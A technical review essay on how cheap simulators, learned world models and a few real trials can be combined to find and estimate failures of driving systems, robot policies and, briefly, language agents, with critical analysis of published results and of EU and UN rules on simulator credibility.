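In the driving example, 3% of episodes in the crude simulator fail, and it reproduces three quarters of the accurate simulator's failures. With $6,000, the team could screen 7,500 scenarios in the crude simulator, then use the accurate one to re-run all 225 that failed. About 112 would be real failures, at $53 each, and the rest would be false alarms. For the same money, the accurate simulator alone would find six failures, at $1,000 each. However, screening would miss about 38 real failures that passed in the crude simulator.

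In this example, screening is worthwhile if the crude simulator reproduces more than 4% of the real failures. That threshold rises to 28% if the crude simulator is only four times cheaper, and to 59% if it is 1.8 times cheaper. For language agents, the TideSand cost measurements and the same 3% failure rate imply that even a free environment would have to reproduce 87% of the failures for GPT-6 Sol and 29% for GPT-6 Luna.

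A failure that doesn't recur in the accurate simulator may still be real if the agent's behavior varies randomly between runs. An agent that fails a scenario on 20% of runs will pass a single confirmation run 80% of the time, even if the two simulators are identical. Five confirmation runs would reproduce the failure at least once 67% of the time, but would take five times as much computation.

### Searching first and confirming afterwards

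Most searches steer towards failures instead of drawing scenarios at random. In adaptive stress testing, a learning program controls the environment and is trained to make the system fail. At every time step it chooses a disturbance, such as a pedestrian's acceleration or an error in a sensor reading. Its reward is the logarithm of that disturbance's probability, and it receives a large penalty if the episode ends without a failure. Adding logarithms is equivalent to multiplying probabilities, so the episode with the highest total reward is the most likely failure.

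*Adaptive Stress Testing* (2018) applied the method to a prototype of ACAS X, a system that warns pilots of impending collisions. The search found several types of near mid-air collision, and the results became part of the case for certifying ACAS X. But the program may need thousands of episodes to learn, which is a problem when each episode runs in a detailed simulator.

In *Finding Failures in High-Fidelity Simulation using Adaptive Stress Testing*, Koren, Nassar and Kochenderfer (2021) do most of the learning in a less accurate simulator that takes less compute to run. Once the search has found a failure there, they replay its disturbances in the accurate simulator until ten steps before the end, and train a program to cause a failure from that point. Each time it succeeds, they move the starting point four steps earlier, towards the beginning of the episode. This is the backward algorithm,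 which other researchers had developed for difficult video games. The program also tries random variations, so it can find a real failure that is similar but not identical to the original.

If five moves in a row produce no failure, Koren and colleagues reject the failure from the low-fidelity simulator as a false alarm. The first attempts last only a few steps each, so rejecting most false alarms should take little computation.

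They tested the method on a simple driving program approaching a pedestrian crossing, with four pairs of simulators. The table gives the number of simulation steps needed to find one collision.

| What the cheap simulator simplifies | Cheap steps | Accurate steps after the cheap search | Accurate steps without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time steps of 0.5 seconds instead of 0.1 | 25,600 | 19,760 | 44,800 |
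| Positions and speeds rounded to one decimal | 57,200 | 13,320 | 46,800 |
| No filter for noisy measurements | 112,000 | 18,600 | 44,800 |
| No simulated laser scanner | 100,000 | 6,330 | 135,000 |

Koren and colleagues count only the steps run in the accurate simulator, which fell by 56% to 95%. If steps in the simplified simulator count too, the case without a noise filter saves computation only when a simplified step takes less than about a quarter as much computation as an accurate one. The two cases with the longest time steps and no laser scanner would save computation even if a simplified step took nearly as much as an accurate one.

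The time saved could be greater in an industrial simulator. In NVIDIA's DriveSim, the backward algorithm found a collision in 4,060 steps, which took ten hours. At that speed, a search of 44,800 steps would take more than four days.

These results are encouraging but narrow. The table gives one figure per setting and doesn't show how much results varied between repeats. Every failure found in the cheap simulator led to one in the accurate simulator, so the experiments provide little evidence of how well the method rejects false alarms. Koren and colleagues also warn that starting from failures in the cheap simulator can make the search worse at finding failures that occur only in the accurate one.

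A learned model can replace the cheap simulator. *DREAMTEST* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests agents that learned by trial and error. It uses logs from the agents' training to train a model that predicts, step by step, what the agent will do, how its surroundings will respond and whether the episode will end in failure. For each new scenario, the model generates an episode and a risk score. In the simplest version of the search, the model scores 3,000 scenarios and the tester runs the 50 riskiest in the real simulator.

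The model's scores only rank the scenarios, and the simulator determines which ones count as failures, so the imagined episodes can be quite inaccurate and still be useful. In a test with a small camera-guided car called DonkeyCar, the imagined car sometimes kept driving past the point where the car crashed in the simulator. This lowered the scores but could leave their order intact. Halving the length of the imagined episodes, however, made the ranking worse for all three agents in the study.

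With 50 confirmation runs, the best version of DreamTest found an average of 14.5 new failures for a parking agent, 21.5 for a simulated humanoid and 12.2 for DonkeyCar. The best of the older prediction methods, which predict failures from the scenario alone without simulating the episode, found 11.2, 17.6 and 6.8 respectively. The difference for the humanoid could be due to chance.

Xu and colleagues also report that random testing found fewer than one DonkeyCar failure in 50 runs. That baseline seems too low, because the car failed on 12.8% of the roads in its training log when they re-ran them, or about six in 50. The random roads may have been easier than the logged ones. If six is the fairer comparison, DreamTest doubled the number of failures per confirmation run.

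Training time also matters. The best version averages ten models, each taking about an hour to train for DonkeyCar, while the 50 confirmation runs take less than half an hour. In ten hours, the simulator could run more than 1,000 random roads. Even at the low reported rate of 0.7 failures per 50 runs, these would produce about 14 failures, more than DreamTest's 12.2. For a simulator this fast, DreamTest is worthwhile only if the tester uses the models for several searches. It makes more sense for tests on physical robots, where 1,000 extra runs may be impractical.

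DreamTest can also miss failures, because nobody runs the scenarios it ranks low. When the parking agent had to park in spaces that were never its goal during training, the ranking was only slightly better than chance (0.63, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect).

### Choosing the simulator during the search

A search can also switch between simulators as it learns. Shahrooei, Kochenderfer and Baheri (2022), in *Falsification of Learning-Based Controllers through Multi-Fidelity Bayesian Optimization*, start from a safety margin, which is positive when the system is safe and negative when it fails. For a car, the margin could be the smallest gap minus half a metre. They model the accurate simulator's margin in scenario x as

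margin_H(x) = η·margin_L(x) + gap(x),

where margin_L is the cheap simulator's margin, η is a constant, and gap(x) is a correction that varies smoothly from one scenario to another. After each run, the method updates its estimates of all three, including how uncertain they are. It then works out how much each possible run would reveal about where the worst scenario lies, divides that by the cost of the run, and picks the scenario and simulator with the highest value. A cheap run wins unless an accurate one is expected to teach the search enough to justify its price.

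On three small control problems, such as balancing a pole on a cart, this reduced the number of accurate runs by 10% to 24%. The savings are modest, and Shahrooei and colleagues assumed that an accurate run took five times as much computation as a less accurate one.

*Optimizing Falsification for Learning-Based Control Systems* (2024) measured the savings in a larger study of five tasks, three of them in driving. Using both simulators reduced the compute per validated failure by 65% in a simulated moon landing, 26% in highway driving and 70% at a roundabout, compared with the same kind of search in the accurate simulator alone. The accurate simulator took 4.5, 14.5 and 27 times as much compute as the less accurate one in these tasks, so a larger difference in compute did not always bring a larger saving. The saving also depended on how much the runs in the less accurate simulator revealed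 about the accurate one.

These percentages are not savings in computing time, because Shahrooei and colleagues defined the cost ratio as the ratio of running times multiplied by a measure of how similar the two simulators' results were. They also made the less accurate simulators by degrading the accurate ones, for example by adding sensor noise or making the other drivers more cautious. Two independently built simulators may differ in less regular ways, and the formula for the margin would then fit less well.

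For the same number of runs, the accurate simulator alone found more validated failures than the mixed search in four of the five tasks. But the mixed search needed less computation per failure because most of its runs used little computation. In highway driving, a better search algorithm that used only the accurate simulator needed less computation per failure than a mixed search with three simulators. A team may therefore gain as much from improving its search algorithm as from adding simulators.

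*Black-Box Safety Validation of Autonomous Systems* (Beard and Baheri, 2022) uses a reinforcement learning program that moves in both directions between a crude simulator and an accurate one. The program counts how often it has tried each action in each situation. It moves up to the accurate simulator after a run of familiar situations and back down when it reaches unfamiliar ones, because mistakes in the crude simulator take less computation. Early in training, it found up to six times as many failures per sample from the accurate simulator as a program that used only that simulator, but the advantage disappeared once both had finished learning. The test was a chase on a grid of 16 squares, with puddles that the crude simulator left out, so it shows that the idea can work but provides little evidence about real driving systems.

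Many simulators have dozens of settings, so there are too many combinations for a tester to treat each one as a separate simulator. *SAVME* (Schlichting, Boord and colleagues, 2023) learns the settings and the dangerous scenarios at the same time. The paper uses a commercial driving simulator with 16 settings, including the number of updates per second, how far the camera can see and whether objects cast shadows. The car had a camera and a laser scanner and faced eight types of situation that have preceded self-driving car crashes.

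During training, SAVME runs every scenario twice, once at the recommended settings (the accurate run) and once at trial settings. The trial settings count as a success if both runs produce the same pass-or-fail result and the trial run stays within a time limit, such as 30% of the accurate run's time. The scenario counts as a success if the system fails in the accurate run. SAVME treats the choices as multi-armed bandits, so it favors values that have often succeeded but still tries those with few trials.

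With the 30% limit, the learned settings took 25% as much time as the accurate simulator. The simulation updated twice a second instead of ten times and left out shadows. The system failed at both the learned and the recommended settings in 74% of the learned scenarios, compared with 17% of random scenarios at the recommended settings. Schlichting and colleagues therefore report finding almost 18 times as many failures in the same time.

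This factor combines a roughly fourfold gain from choosing better scenarios with a fourfold gain from faster runs. The second gain disappears if the tester has to confirm each failure. At least 74% of the fast runs fail, so the condition for screening becomes q > 0.25 + 0.74, and the fast settings would have to reproduce 99% of the real failures. Running the learned scenarios directly in the accurate simulator would work about as well. In general, a fast simulator is most useful for screening when failures are rare, because once a search has learned where the failures are, confirming them takes up most of the time that the fast runs save.

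SAVME's results also varied a lot. Limits of 40%, 30% and 20% produced settings with almost the same running time, but the share of runs that failed in both simulators was 41%, 74% and 29%, respectively. Schlichting and colleagues suspect that the 20% limit was too strict to learn from. That wouldn't explain why 40% did worse than 30%, so luck in training may also have affected the results.

Although SAVME ran every scenario twice, after 50 to 80 minutes it had found more failures than random testing in the accurate simulator. Starting from the settings it had already learned increased the number of failures it found in two new types of situation by 50% to 100%.

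In *Joint Falsification and Fidelity Settings Optimization for Validation of Safety-Critical Systems*, Baheri and Kochenderfer (2023) mathematically analyse a similar combination, in which a failure search runs inside a loop that tunes the simulator. Their guarantees assume that small changes in the settings cause only small changes in the safety margin. That assumption is reasonable for a time step but not for switching a camera on or off.

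### Predicting when the simulators agree

SimFusion, Sorokin and colleagues' search method, learns to predict whether a low-fidelity simulator will give the same verdict as a high-fidelity one. They expected this to be easier than predicting how the driving system will behave. The approach also suits search because many of the scenarios tried are safe in both simulators, so the verdicts match.

Sorokin and colleagues ran 592 scenarios in both simulators and recorded whether the verdicts matched. They used these results to train a classifier that estimates the probability of agreement from a scenario's parameters, such as the speeds of the car and the pedestrian. During the search, a genetic algorithm keeps the scenarios that came closest to failure, then combines and alters them to make new ones. A new scenario runs in the cheap simulator if the classifier's estimate is above 0.8, and in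 the accurate one otherwise. A higher threshold would miss fewer failures but require more runs in the accurate simulator.

The tests covered two driving systems that also run on real research vehicles, Autoware Mini and FrenetiX. Autoware Mini faced a pedestrian crossing the road, which tests emergency braking, and a slower car cutting in. Its accurate simulator was CARLA, with a simulated laser scanner and rigid-body physics. Its simpler simulator gave the software exact positions and used the bicycle model of vehicle motion. FrenetiX, which plans a car's path, changed lanes on a busy highway. Its accurate simulator was BeamNG.tech, which models how vehicles deform, and its simpler one was the two-dimensional CommonRoad.

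Sorokin and colleagues compared SimFusion with searches that used only one simulator and with a search that used a learned predictor. The predictor estimates how close a scenario is to failure, and the search skips the run in the accurate simulator when the predictor's confidence is high. All four methods used the same genetic algorithm and the same amount of time per search. The table gives the average numbers of validated failures and tested scenarios over six searches.

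| Scenario and time per search | Cheap simulator only | Accurate simulator only | Learned predictor | SimFusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency braking, 3 hours | 17 of 663 | 76 of 360 | 164 of 310 | 247 of 410 |
| Cut-in, 2.5 hours | 0 of 613 | 129 of 320 | 88 of 825 | 177 of 305 |
| Highway lane change, 6 hours | 6 of 273 | 16 of 70 | 37 of 267 | 44 of 118 |

Used alone, the less accurate simulator produced no validated failures in six searches, even though it ran nearly twice as many cut-in tests as the accurate one. The genetic algorithm builds each new set of scenarios from the previous results, so misleading results can lead the whole search away from the real failures. Running more tests on this simulator, or making each test use less compute, would not have fixed this.

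SimFusion found 3.2 times as many validated failures as the accurate simulator in emergency braking, 1.4 times as many in the cut-in and 2.7 times as many on the highway. The comparison favours SimFusion because the time limits don't include the runs that confirmed failures from the cheap simulator. But even if every scenario it ran in the cheap simulator had needed a confirmation run, SimFusion would still have found more failures per hour than the accurate simulator. The margin would have been small for the cut-in, at about 56 an hour against 51.

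### Where SimFusion's advantage comes from

The less accurate simulators were only 1.8 to 4 times faster than the accurate ones, and their speed explains little of the result for Autoware Mini. In emergency braking, SimFusion tested just 14% more scenarios than the accurate simulator alone, but 60% of its scenarios failed, compared with 21% for the accurate simulator. In the cut-in, it tested 5% fewer scenarios and still found more failures. Speed mattered more on the highway, where SimFusion tested 1.7 times as many scenarios and each was 1.6 times as likely to fail.

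Speeding up the less accurate simulator would not have helped SimFusion much either. The classifier sent between 46% and 72% of the scenarios to the accurate simulator, and those runs took up roughly 70% to 80% of the time. If the other runs had taken no time, SimFusion could have tested only about 1.3 to 1.5 times as many scenarios. A team whose fast simulator runs a hundred times faster than its accurate one would need to rely on the fast one far more often to benefit from its speed, and a simulator that fast would probably agree with the accurate one less often. Sorokin and colleagues tried only one pair of simulators for each driving system, so their results don't show whether the extra speed would outweigh the lower agreement.

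The SimFusion paper tests the classifier's contribution by replacing it with a random choice between the two simulators. SimFusion found 17% more failures than random choice for Autoware Mini and 22% more for FrenetiX. On the highway, random choice would have found about 36 failures, compared with 44 for SimFusion and 16 for the accurate simulator alone. These figures suggest that most of the improvement came from mixing the simulators and a smaller amount from the classifier. The paper instead attributes the advantage to the classifier's learned predictions rather than to having two simulators.

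It isn't clear why random mixing works so well. Sorokin and colleagues point out that the search gets different information from each simulator about which scenarios are close to failure. Using both may keep the genetic algorithm from settling too early on one type of scenario, but they did not test this.

The classifier must also save more time than it takes to train. Collecting the paired runs for Autoware Mini took 7.4 hours. In emergency braking, SimFusion needed 44 seconds per validated failure excluding this time, and 62 seconds with it spread over six searches. The accurate simulator alone needed 142 seconds. With only one search, SimFusion would need about 152 seconds per failure, which is slower than the accurate simulator alone, but with two searches it would be faster.

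Random choice is harder to beat because it needs no training. If the 17% difference holds for emergency braking, random choice would take about 51 seconds per failure, and the classifier would save enough time to make up for its training only after about 15 searches. A team that updates its driving software often may not run that many searches with one classifier, because a new version can change where the simulators agree. Sorokin and colleagues reused the classifier only on the same version of the software. It would be sensible to try random choice first and train a classifier only if the software will stay the same for a while.

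### Failures that SimFusion missed

The two simulators gave the same verdict in 78.5% of the paired scenarios for Autoware Mini and 62.3% for FrenetiX. Most of the agreement came from scenarios that passed in both simulators, and only 1.7% of all scenarios failed in both. These agreement rates are therefore a poor measure of correlation. The correlation can't be calculated from the paper, because its precision and recall figures don't match its agreement figures.

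The simulators rarely agreed on a failure, so the scenarios that SimFusion left in the less accurate simulator needed checking. Sorokin and colleagues re-ran a sample of scenarios that had passed there, this time in the accurate simulator, and 20% of the emergency braking scenarios and 16% of the highway scenarios failed. The classifier's training results suggest a similar rate for emergency braking, since about one in five of its predictions that the simulators would agree was wrong.

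These shares are lower than the failure rates among all the scenarios SimFusion tested, which were 60% and 37%, so a pass in the low-fidelity simulator is some evidence of safety, but far from proof. In emergency braking, SimFusion ran about 170 scenarios per search in the low-fidelity simulator. If nearly all of them passed, SimFusion missed about 30 real failures per search, in addition to the 247 it found.

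A tester can check for missed failures by routinely taking a random sample of the scenarios that the agent passed in the cheap simulator and re-running them in a more accurate one. The results give an estimate of how many failures the search is missing, and any failures in the sample may point to a fault that the cheap simulator can't reproduce. If there are many, the tester can raise the threshold or stop using the cheap simulator for that type of scenario.

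### Failure counts, failure rates and variety

These counts don't measure how often the software would fail in real use, because the searches did not choose scenarios in proportion to how often they occur there. In emergency braking, the same driving software failed in 21% of scenarios in the accurate search and 60% in SimFusion's. The counts also depend on how failure is defined. On the highway, a car that ended up more than two metres from its goal counted as a failure even if it hadn't come close to another vehicle.

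A high failure count can also come from many versions of the same fault. To measure variety, Sorokin and colleagues described each failed episode by features such as the smallest gap, the top speed and the hardest braking, and grouped similar failures with a clustering algorithm. They measured coverage, the share of groups in which a method found at least one failure, and entropy, which is higher when the failures are spread evenly over the groups.

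SimFusion had the highest coverage in all three scenarios. In emergency braking it covered 94% of the groups, compared with 60% for the accurate simulator alone. But its entropy there was only 43%, compared with 80% for the accurate simulator, so most of its 247 failures fell into a few groups. Coverage also favours methods that find many failures, since each failure is another chance to reach a new group. And about half of the failures used to form the groups were SimFusion's, so the groups partly reflect the kinds of failure it tends to find.

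The number of groups depends on how finely the algorithm divides the failures, so Xu and colleagues repeated their comparison with every number of groups from 2 to 40. DreamTest usually covered the most groups. They also excluded exact repeats of failures from the training log, which greatly changed the results for searches that start from known failures. When DreamTest guided a genetic algorithm on DonkeyCar, an average of nearly 37 of the 50 confirmation runs failed, but 33 of those failures were already in the log. The remaining four or so usually belonged to a single group.

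## How well do simulated results carry over to real robots and cars?

In most of the comparisons so far, the accurate environment was another simulator. With a car or a robot, the tester can also run the scenario on the physical machine. A physical trial is the most accurate kind of episode and usually the most expensive.

Even physical trials are noisy. In *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025) note that a robot may succeed once and fail once from the same starting position because the lighting or an object's placement changed slightly. They also note that most robot studies report a success rate based on only 20 to 40 trials. With 30 trials and a success rate of 50%, the standard error is nine percentage points, so a study of that size can't detect a small error in a simulator.

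### Three measures of agreement

The strictest measure is how often the verdicts match when researchers run the same scenario in simulation and on the robot. More often, researchers compare averages by running several policies in both environments and calculating the correlation r between the simulated and real success rates. An r of 1 means the points, one per policy, lie exactly on a rising straight line.

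The third measure is whether the simulator ranks the policies in the right order. Many robot studies use the mean maximum rank violation, or MMRV. If Rᵢ is the real success rate of policy i and there are N policies, then

MMRV = (1/N) Σᵢ maxⱼ |Rᵢ − Rⱼ| · 1{the simulator puts i and j in the wrong order}.

For each policy, this metric takes the simulator's worst mistake in ranking that policy against another, measured by the difference in the two policies' real-world performance. It then averages these values over all policies. A value of zero means the simulator ranked every pair correctly.

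A simulator can do perfectly on the last two measures and still be badly wrong about failure rates, as in this invented example.

| Policy | Real failure rate | Simulated failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| A | 4% | 0.5% |
| B | 10% | 2.0% |
| C | 20% | 4.5% |

The simulator ranks the three policies correctly, so the MMRV is zero, and r is exactly 1. A team that wants the best policy can rely on this simulator. But if the limit for release is a failure rate of 5%, all three policies pass in simulation and only A passes in reality.

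A simulator can also estimate failure rates closely and still rank two policies in the wrong order. If the policies fail in 4% and 5% of real-world trials and the simulator gives 4.8% and 4.2%, each estimate is off by only 0.8 percentage points, but the worse policy appears safer.

A simulator is a good control variate only if its verdicts correlate with the real verdicts on the same scenarios for a single policy. A high correlation across policies doesn't guarantee this, because a simulator could predict every policy's average result and still be no better than chance at predicting which episodes fail.

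### Driving tests

*Mind the Gap!* (2021), by Stocco and colleagues, was the first study to compare simulated and physical tests of a complete self-driving system. It used a small-scale electric car and a virtual copy of it. The neural network's individual steering decisions carried over well from virtual images to real ones, but the car's position in its lane and the network's uncertainty about its own predictions did not always carry over. A likely reason is that each steering decision changes the camera's next image, so small differences can build up over a drive. Stocco and colleagues concluded that checking a network's predictions on recorded images is not enough, and that the network also has to be tested while driving the car.

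They also tried adversarial attacks, which alter camera images to mislead the network. Virtual images were much easier to corrupt than real ones, and the resulting failures did not correlate with failures in the real world. Using such attacks to search for failures in simulation would therefore produce many false alarms.

Little newer evidence of this kind exists for cars. The driving experiments in the earlier sections, including those from 2026, took place entirely in simulation. Researchers have run far more physical comparisons on robot arms, where a failure usually means a dropped object.

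### Robot arms

SIMPLER (2024), by Li, Hsu and others, set the pattern for studies of robot arms. It tested policies that follow written instructions. According to Badithela and colleagues, SIMPLER adjusted the simulated motion to match the real robot and edited the images to look like the real scene. Its rankings of the policies then matched the rankings from real-robot tests.

Later studies have mostly confirmed that rankings carry over, but the simulated success rates have large errors, too high in some studies and too low in others. In *SO-101 Bench* (2026), every policy succeeded more often in simulation than on the real arm, by 9 to 31 percentage points. *DREAM* (2026) rebuilt real scenes in simulation and tested three policies on two tasks. Its simulated success rates were 7 to 14 points too low, except in one case where they matched the real rate. *GSWorld* (2025) compared two policies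 on four tasks, and its simulated rates were 6 to 20 points too low in all eight cases.

*DREAM* ranked its three policies correctly on both tasks, with correlations of 0.98 and 0.99. A random ordering of three policies would be correct on a given task one time in six, so the correct rankings are weaker evidence than they seem.

*SO-101 Bench* compares simulated and real results episode by episode, which reveals many mismatches that the averages hide. The simulated and real outcomes matched in 56% to 91% of paired episodes, depending on the policy. Of the 67 mismatches, 57 were successes in simulation and failures on the real robot. One policy, GR00T N1.7, put an object into a bin in all nine simulated attempts but only three of nine real ones. *SO-101 Bench* attributes most of the poor results on bin tasks to the real plastic bin, which was much lighter than the simulated one and so easier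 to knock aside. Correcting the simulated bin's weight would probably improve the estimate more than running thousands of extra episodes.

*SO-101 Bench* recommends treating simulated success rates as an upper bound and trusting the comparisons between policies. Those comparisons held for the policies in that study, but they may not for policies with similar real success rates. If the simulator adds 9 points to one policy's success rate and 31 to another's, it can reverse their order when their real rates differ by less than 22 points.

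Correlations also depend on which tasks the researchers include. In *X2Real* (2026), the correlation between simulated and real success rates was 0.96 on general tasks, but adding three precision tasks lowered it to 0.74. The policy put a pair of glasses on a shelf in 70% of real trials but in none of the simulated ones. On another task the success rates were fairly close, at 100% and 80%, but the robot behaved differently in the two environments.

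Different tasks also need different kinds of fidelity. *Real-to-Sim Robot Policy Evaluation with Gaussian Splatting Simulation of Soft-Body Interactions* (2025) reconstructed the appearance of scenes from photographs and tested the simulator with parts of it removed. Correct colours mattered more for pushing a T-shaped block, where the correlation between simulated and real results was 0.53 without the colour correction and 0.91 without the physics adjustment. Correct physics mattered more for packing a soft toy, where the correlation was 0.69 without the physics adjustment and 0.81 without the colour correction.

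### Success carries over better than safety

All of these figures measure whether the robot completed its task. *MANIGUARD* (2026) also measured how often the robot broke a safety rule during the task. The researchers tested three policies in four settings, running each combination 30 times in simulation and 30 times on a physical Franka arm, for a total of 360 physical runs. The tasks were picking objects out of clutter and opening a cabinet drawer.

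The correlation between simulated and real rates was 0.91 for task success and 0.88 for success without a violation, but only 0.09 for the violation rate. In six cases, one policy had a higher violation rate than another in the simulator, and the same policy had the higher rate on the physical robot in only two of them.

Twelve pairs of rates are too few to estimate a correlation precisely. If the pairs are independent, the 95% interval for the correlation runs from about −0.5 to 0.6 for violation rates and from about 0.7 to 0.97 for task success. Noise may also explain part of the low correlation for violations, since each rate comes from only 30 runs. Still, the result is a clear reason not to treat a simulator's record of predicting task success as evidence that it can measure safety.

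The unsafe behaviour itself carried over. One policy opened the drawer only after knocking over an object, both in simulation and on the real arm. A tester could have found this fault in simulation, but would have needed physical trials to measure how often it occurred.

### Learned world models

Building a simulated copy of a kitchen takes a lot of work, most of which can be avoided with a learned world model. Researchers train a video model to predict what a robot's camera will show after each action, and the policy then acts inside the generated video. A person or another model labels the result as a success or failure.

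*PlayWorld* (2026) made the largest comparison by number of policies, using a world model trained on data from robots playing with objects on their own. Each of 18 policies, deliberately varied in quality, ran 20 times on the real robot and 50 times in the world model. The real and simulated success rates had a correlation of 0.88, and the model also produced roughly the right mix of failure types. The varied quality makes a high correlation easier to reach, because even a crude evaluator can separate very good policies from very bad ones.

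*Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.983 over six policies, each with the same 90 sessions. But its world model received each session's full action sequence, so the policy never had to react to the generated images. The result shows that the model can predict the outcome of known actions. If those actions come from real trials, the prediction doesn't reduce the number of trials needed. The result also doesn't show whether errors build up when the policy and the world model respond to each other. This is the same gap Stocco and colleagues found between steering predictions and driving.

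*WorldGym* (2025) did let the policies react. Its world model tended to underestimate how well policies did when their actions resembled the training data, and to overestimate it when the actions were unusual. This is a problem for safety testing because a robot that does something unusual is more likely to cause harm, and the simulated results would tend to understate that risk. Other world models err in either direction. Pretrained models in *WEAVER, Better, Faster, Longer* (2026) underestimated the policies, and further training on real data raised the correlation to 0.87. In *Persistent Robot World Models* (2026), both models compared made the tasks too easy.

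World models can also be run less accurately to fit in more episodes. Many of them generate each image by refining it in several steps, and fewer steps take less computation. *Video World Models Need Predictable Latents* (2026) ran three policies on 17 tasks in five world models. With only two steps, the models trained purely to reconstruct images ranked the policy Octo above OpenVLA, the reverse of the real order. Two models trained to make their internal representations predictable over time kept the right order.

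### Correcting a simulator with a few real trials

A tester can measure a simulator's error on a small number of real trials and subtract it from the simulated results. Badithela and colleagues' SureSim method does this with prediction-powered inference, a statistical technique that combines a few trusted measurements with many less reliable predictions.

The set-up is the one for a control variate, with n + N scenarios run in simulation and a random n of them also run on the real robot. Let Yᵢ be the real score in scenario i and fᵢ the simulated one, both between 0 and 1. The estimate of the real average is

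(1/n) Σ (Yᵢ − fᵢ) + (1/(n + N)) Σ fᵢ,

where the first sum covers the paired scenarios and the second covers all of them. The first term, called the rectifier, is the simulator's average error with its sign reversed. The second is the simulator's average score. The weight is fixed at 1.

SureSim adds a confidence interval that holds for any number of trials. At the 90% level, the interval contains the true average at least 90% of the time, whatever the quality of the simulator. Ordinary control variate intervals rely on an estimate of the variance, which can be too low when there are few real trials. Badithela and colleagues checked this by using one simulator in place of reality and a second, with different lighting, as the simulator. As they added simulated runs, the control variate interval sometimes became less likely to contain the true average.

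For the physical tests, they gathered about 120 objects, mostly toy kitchen items, and made a 3D model of each from a single photograph. The extra simulated runs used objects from an online library. The first policy had learned from 200 demonstrations to put a tomato on a plate, and they tested whether it could handle other objects. The second was π0, a general-purpose robot model that they had trained further on seven objects. They tested π0 once with four starting positions for the object and once with only the three easier ones.

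| | Tomato policy | π0, four positions | π0, three positions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paired evaluations | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| Extra simulated evaluations | 700 | 2,100 | 2,100 |
| Average real score | 0.246 | 0.825 | 0.983 |
| Correlation of paired scores | 0.70 | 0.59 | −0.05 |
| Variance of real scores | 0.104 | 0.138 | 0.014 |
| Variance of real minus simulated scores | 0.054 | 0.090 | 0.029 |
| Real trials saved | over 25% | over 20% | none |

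For the tomato policy, SureSim reduced the average interval width from 0.187 to 0.160. Real trials alone would have needed about 80 objects to match this result, instead of the 60 used with SureSim. Each object took five physical runs, so SureSim saved about 100 runs.

The variances in the table would allow larger reductions in real trials, up to 48% for the tomato policy and 35% for π0 with four positions, given unlimited simulation and a large sample. The actual reductions are smaller partly because the method's guarantee holds even for small samples. Extra simulation can't raise the reductions above these limits. In the π0 test with four positions, the interval had almost stopped shrinking after 500 extra simulated evaluations.

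In the last column, π0 succeeded almost every time, which left very little variation for the simulator to predict. Subtracting the simulated scores added noise and doubled the variance. Giving those scores a weight near zero would have prevented that increase, but it would not have saved any trials. A safety test of a good system looks more like this column than the other two, because most episodes pass and the few failures may depend on details that the simulator lacks.

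Badithela and colleagues also took some care to get the correlations of 0.70 and 0.59. They used the same random seed for the policy in both environments, and for each real starting position they averaged 20 simulated runs from positions within a two-centimetre square. They gave partial credit for steps such as grasping the object, which gives more information than a pass or fail. Averaging is a good use of extra simulated episodes because it makes each expensive physical trial more informative.

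The guarantee depends on the simulated and real scenarios coming from the same population. In the π0 test with four positions, the average simulated score was 0.820 on copies of the real objects and 0.772 on the objects from the library. This difference may be chance, but if the library objects are harder, they bias the estimate downward by nearly five percentage points. Badithela and colleagues acknowledge that a large collection of real objects with matching 3D models would be ideal, but none exists yet.

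SureSim is most useful to a team that will test many policies with the same simulator. For π0 it saved about 15 physical trials, which would hardly justify the work of scanning the room, calibrating the cameras and modelling 120 objects. Each new policy also needs its own paired trials. An interval 16 points wide can't show that failures are rare, and showing that still takes hundreds of real trials without a failure.

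### Official proof that a simulator is credible

Regulators of automated vehicles face the same problem, since manufacturers want to use simulated tests as evidence of safety. In the European Union, the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) allows simulation but says that approval testing "may not be based solely on computer simulations". The approval authority must conduct or witness a set of physical tests, including lane keeping and stopping for a pedestrian where these apply to the vehicle.

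Part 4 of the regulation's Annex III sets out what the manufacturer has to show about its simulator. The main requirements are:

- a description of the simulator's assumptions, limitations and sources of uncertainty, and of the level of fidelity it needs
- a comparison with real measurements, such as how often the sensors detect an object or when the car starts to brake, in scenarios that cover as much as possible of the conditions the simulator will represent
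- a "justification that the tolerance for sim-real correlation is acceptable for the test objective"
- an analysis of which inputs affect the results most, and of how errors in the data, the parameters and the modelling choices carry through to the final result
- safety margins that reflect the remaining uncertainty

The authority reviews this documentation and may run its own physical tests to check the simulator. A March 2026 amendment, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481*, added detailed rules for automated parking and left the credibility requirements unchanged.

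The regulation sets no minimum correlation. The manufacturer chooses the threshold and then shows that the simulator meets it. This is partly sensible, because the accuracy a simulator needs depends on what it is used to test. But the simulator in the invented example above would pass a threshold for correlation alone, even though it missed most of the failures. An assessor should therefore also ask for the difference between simulated and real failure rates for the kind of failure the simulated tests are supposed to rule out.

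Worldwide rules on automated driving are close to taking effect. The United Nations vehicle forum adopted a regulation on 24 June 2026, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026), but it isn't yet in force. Under a 30 July notice from the United Nations (2026), it counts as adopted after six months unless more than a fifth of the participating countries object. A parallel text covers countries such as the United States, which can decide how much of it to put into national law, according to NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026).

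The new rules also let manufacturers choose the level of fidelity. London's *Simulation Just Became a Legal Requirement*, an article from a company that sells driving simulators, explains that the draft of the parallel text requires manufacturers to account for any discrepancy between simulated and real results, and to make the quality of the simulation proportionate to the risk. In *UNECE WP.29 R185 Requires Coverage*, Foretellix, a software vendor, quotes a paragraph of the UN regulation under which assessors check "the combined coverage of the testing results from all pillars", meaning simulation, track and road. Foretellix reads this as letting a manufacturer close a gap in one kind of test with evidence from another. The number of track tests a manufacturer needs would then depend on which conditions its simulator has been shown to reproduce.

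## Does a more realistic environment change how safe a language agent looks?

In some safety tests of language agents, a second language model emulates the tools by writing their replies. Ruan and colleagues introduced this approach in 2023 with ToolEmu, which used GPT-4 to imitate 311 tools in 144 test cases, according to Li and colleagues' survey of agent safety benchmarks. A language model also judged whether the agent had acted unsafely.

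Human reviewers judged that 68.8% of the failures ToolEmu flagged were realistic risks. The safest agent failed 23.9% of the time. If 68.8% of its failures were realistic, its corrected rate would be about 16%, plus any failures that ToolEmu missed. A reviewer's opinion that a failure could happen is also weaker evidence than seeing it happen with working tools.

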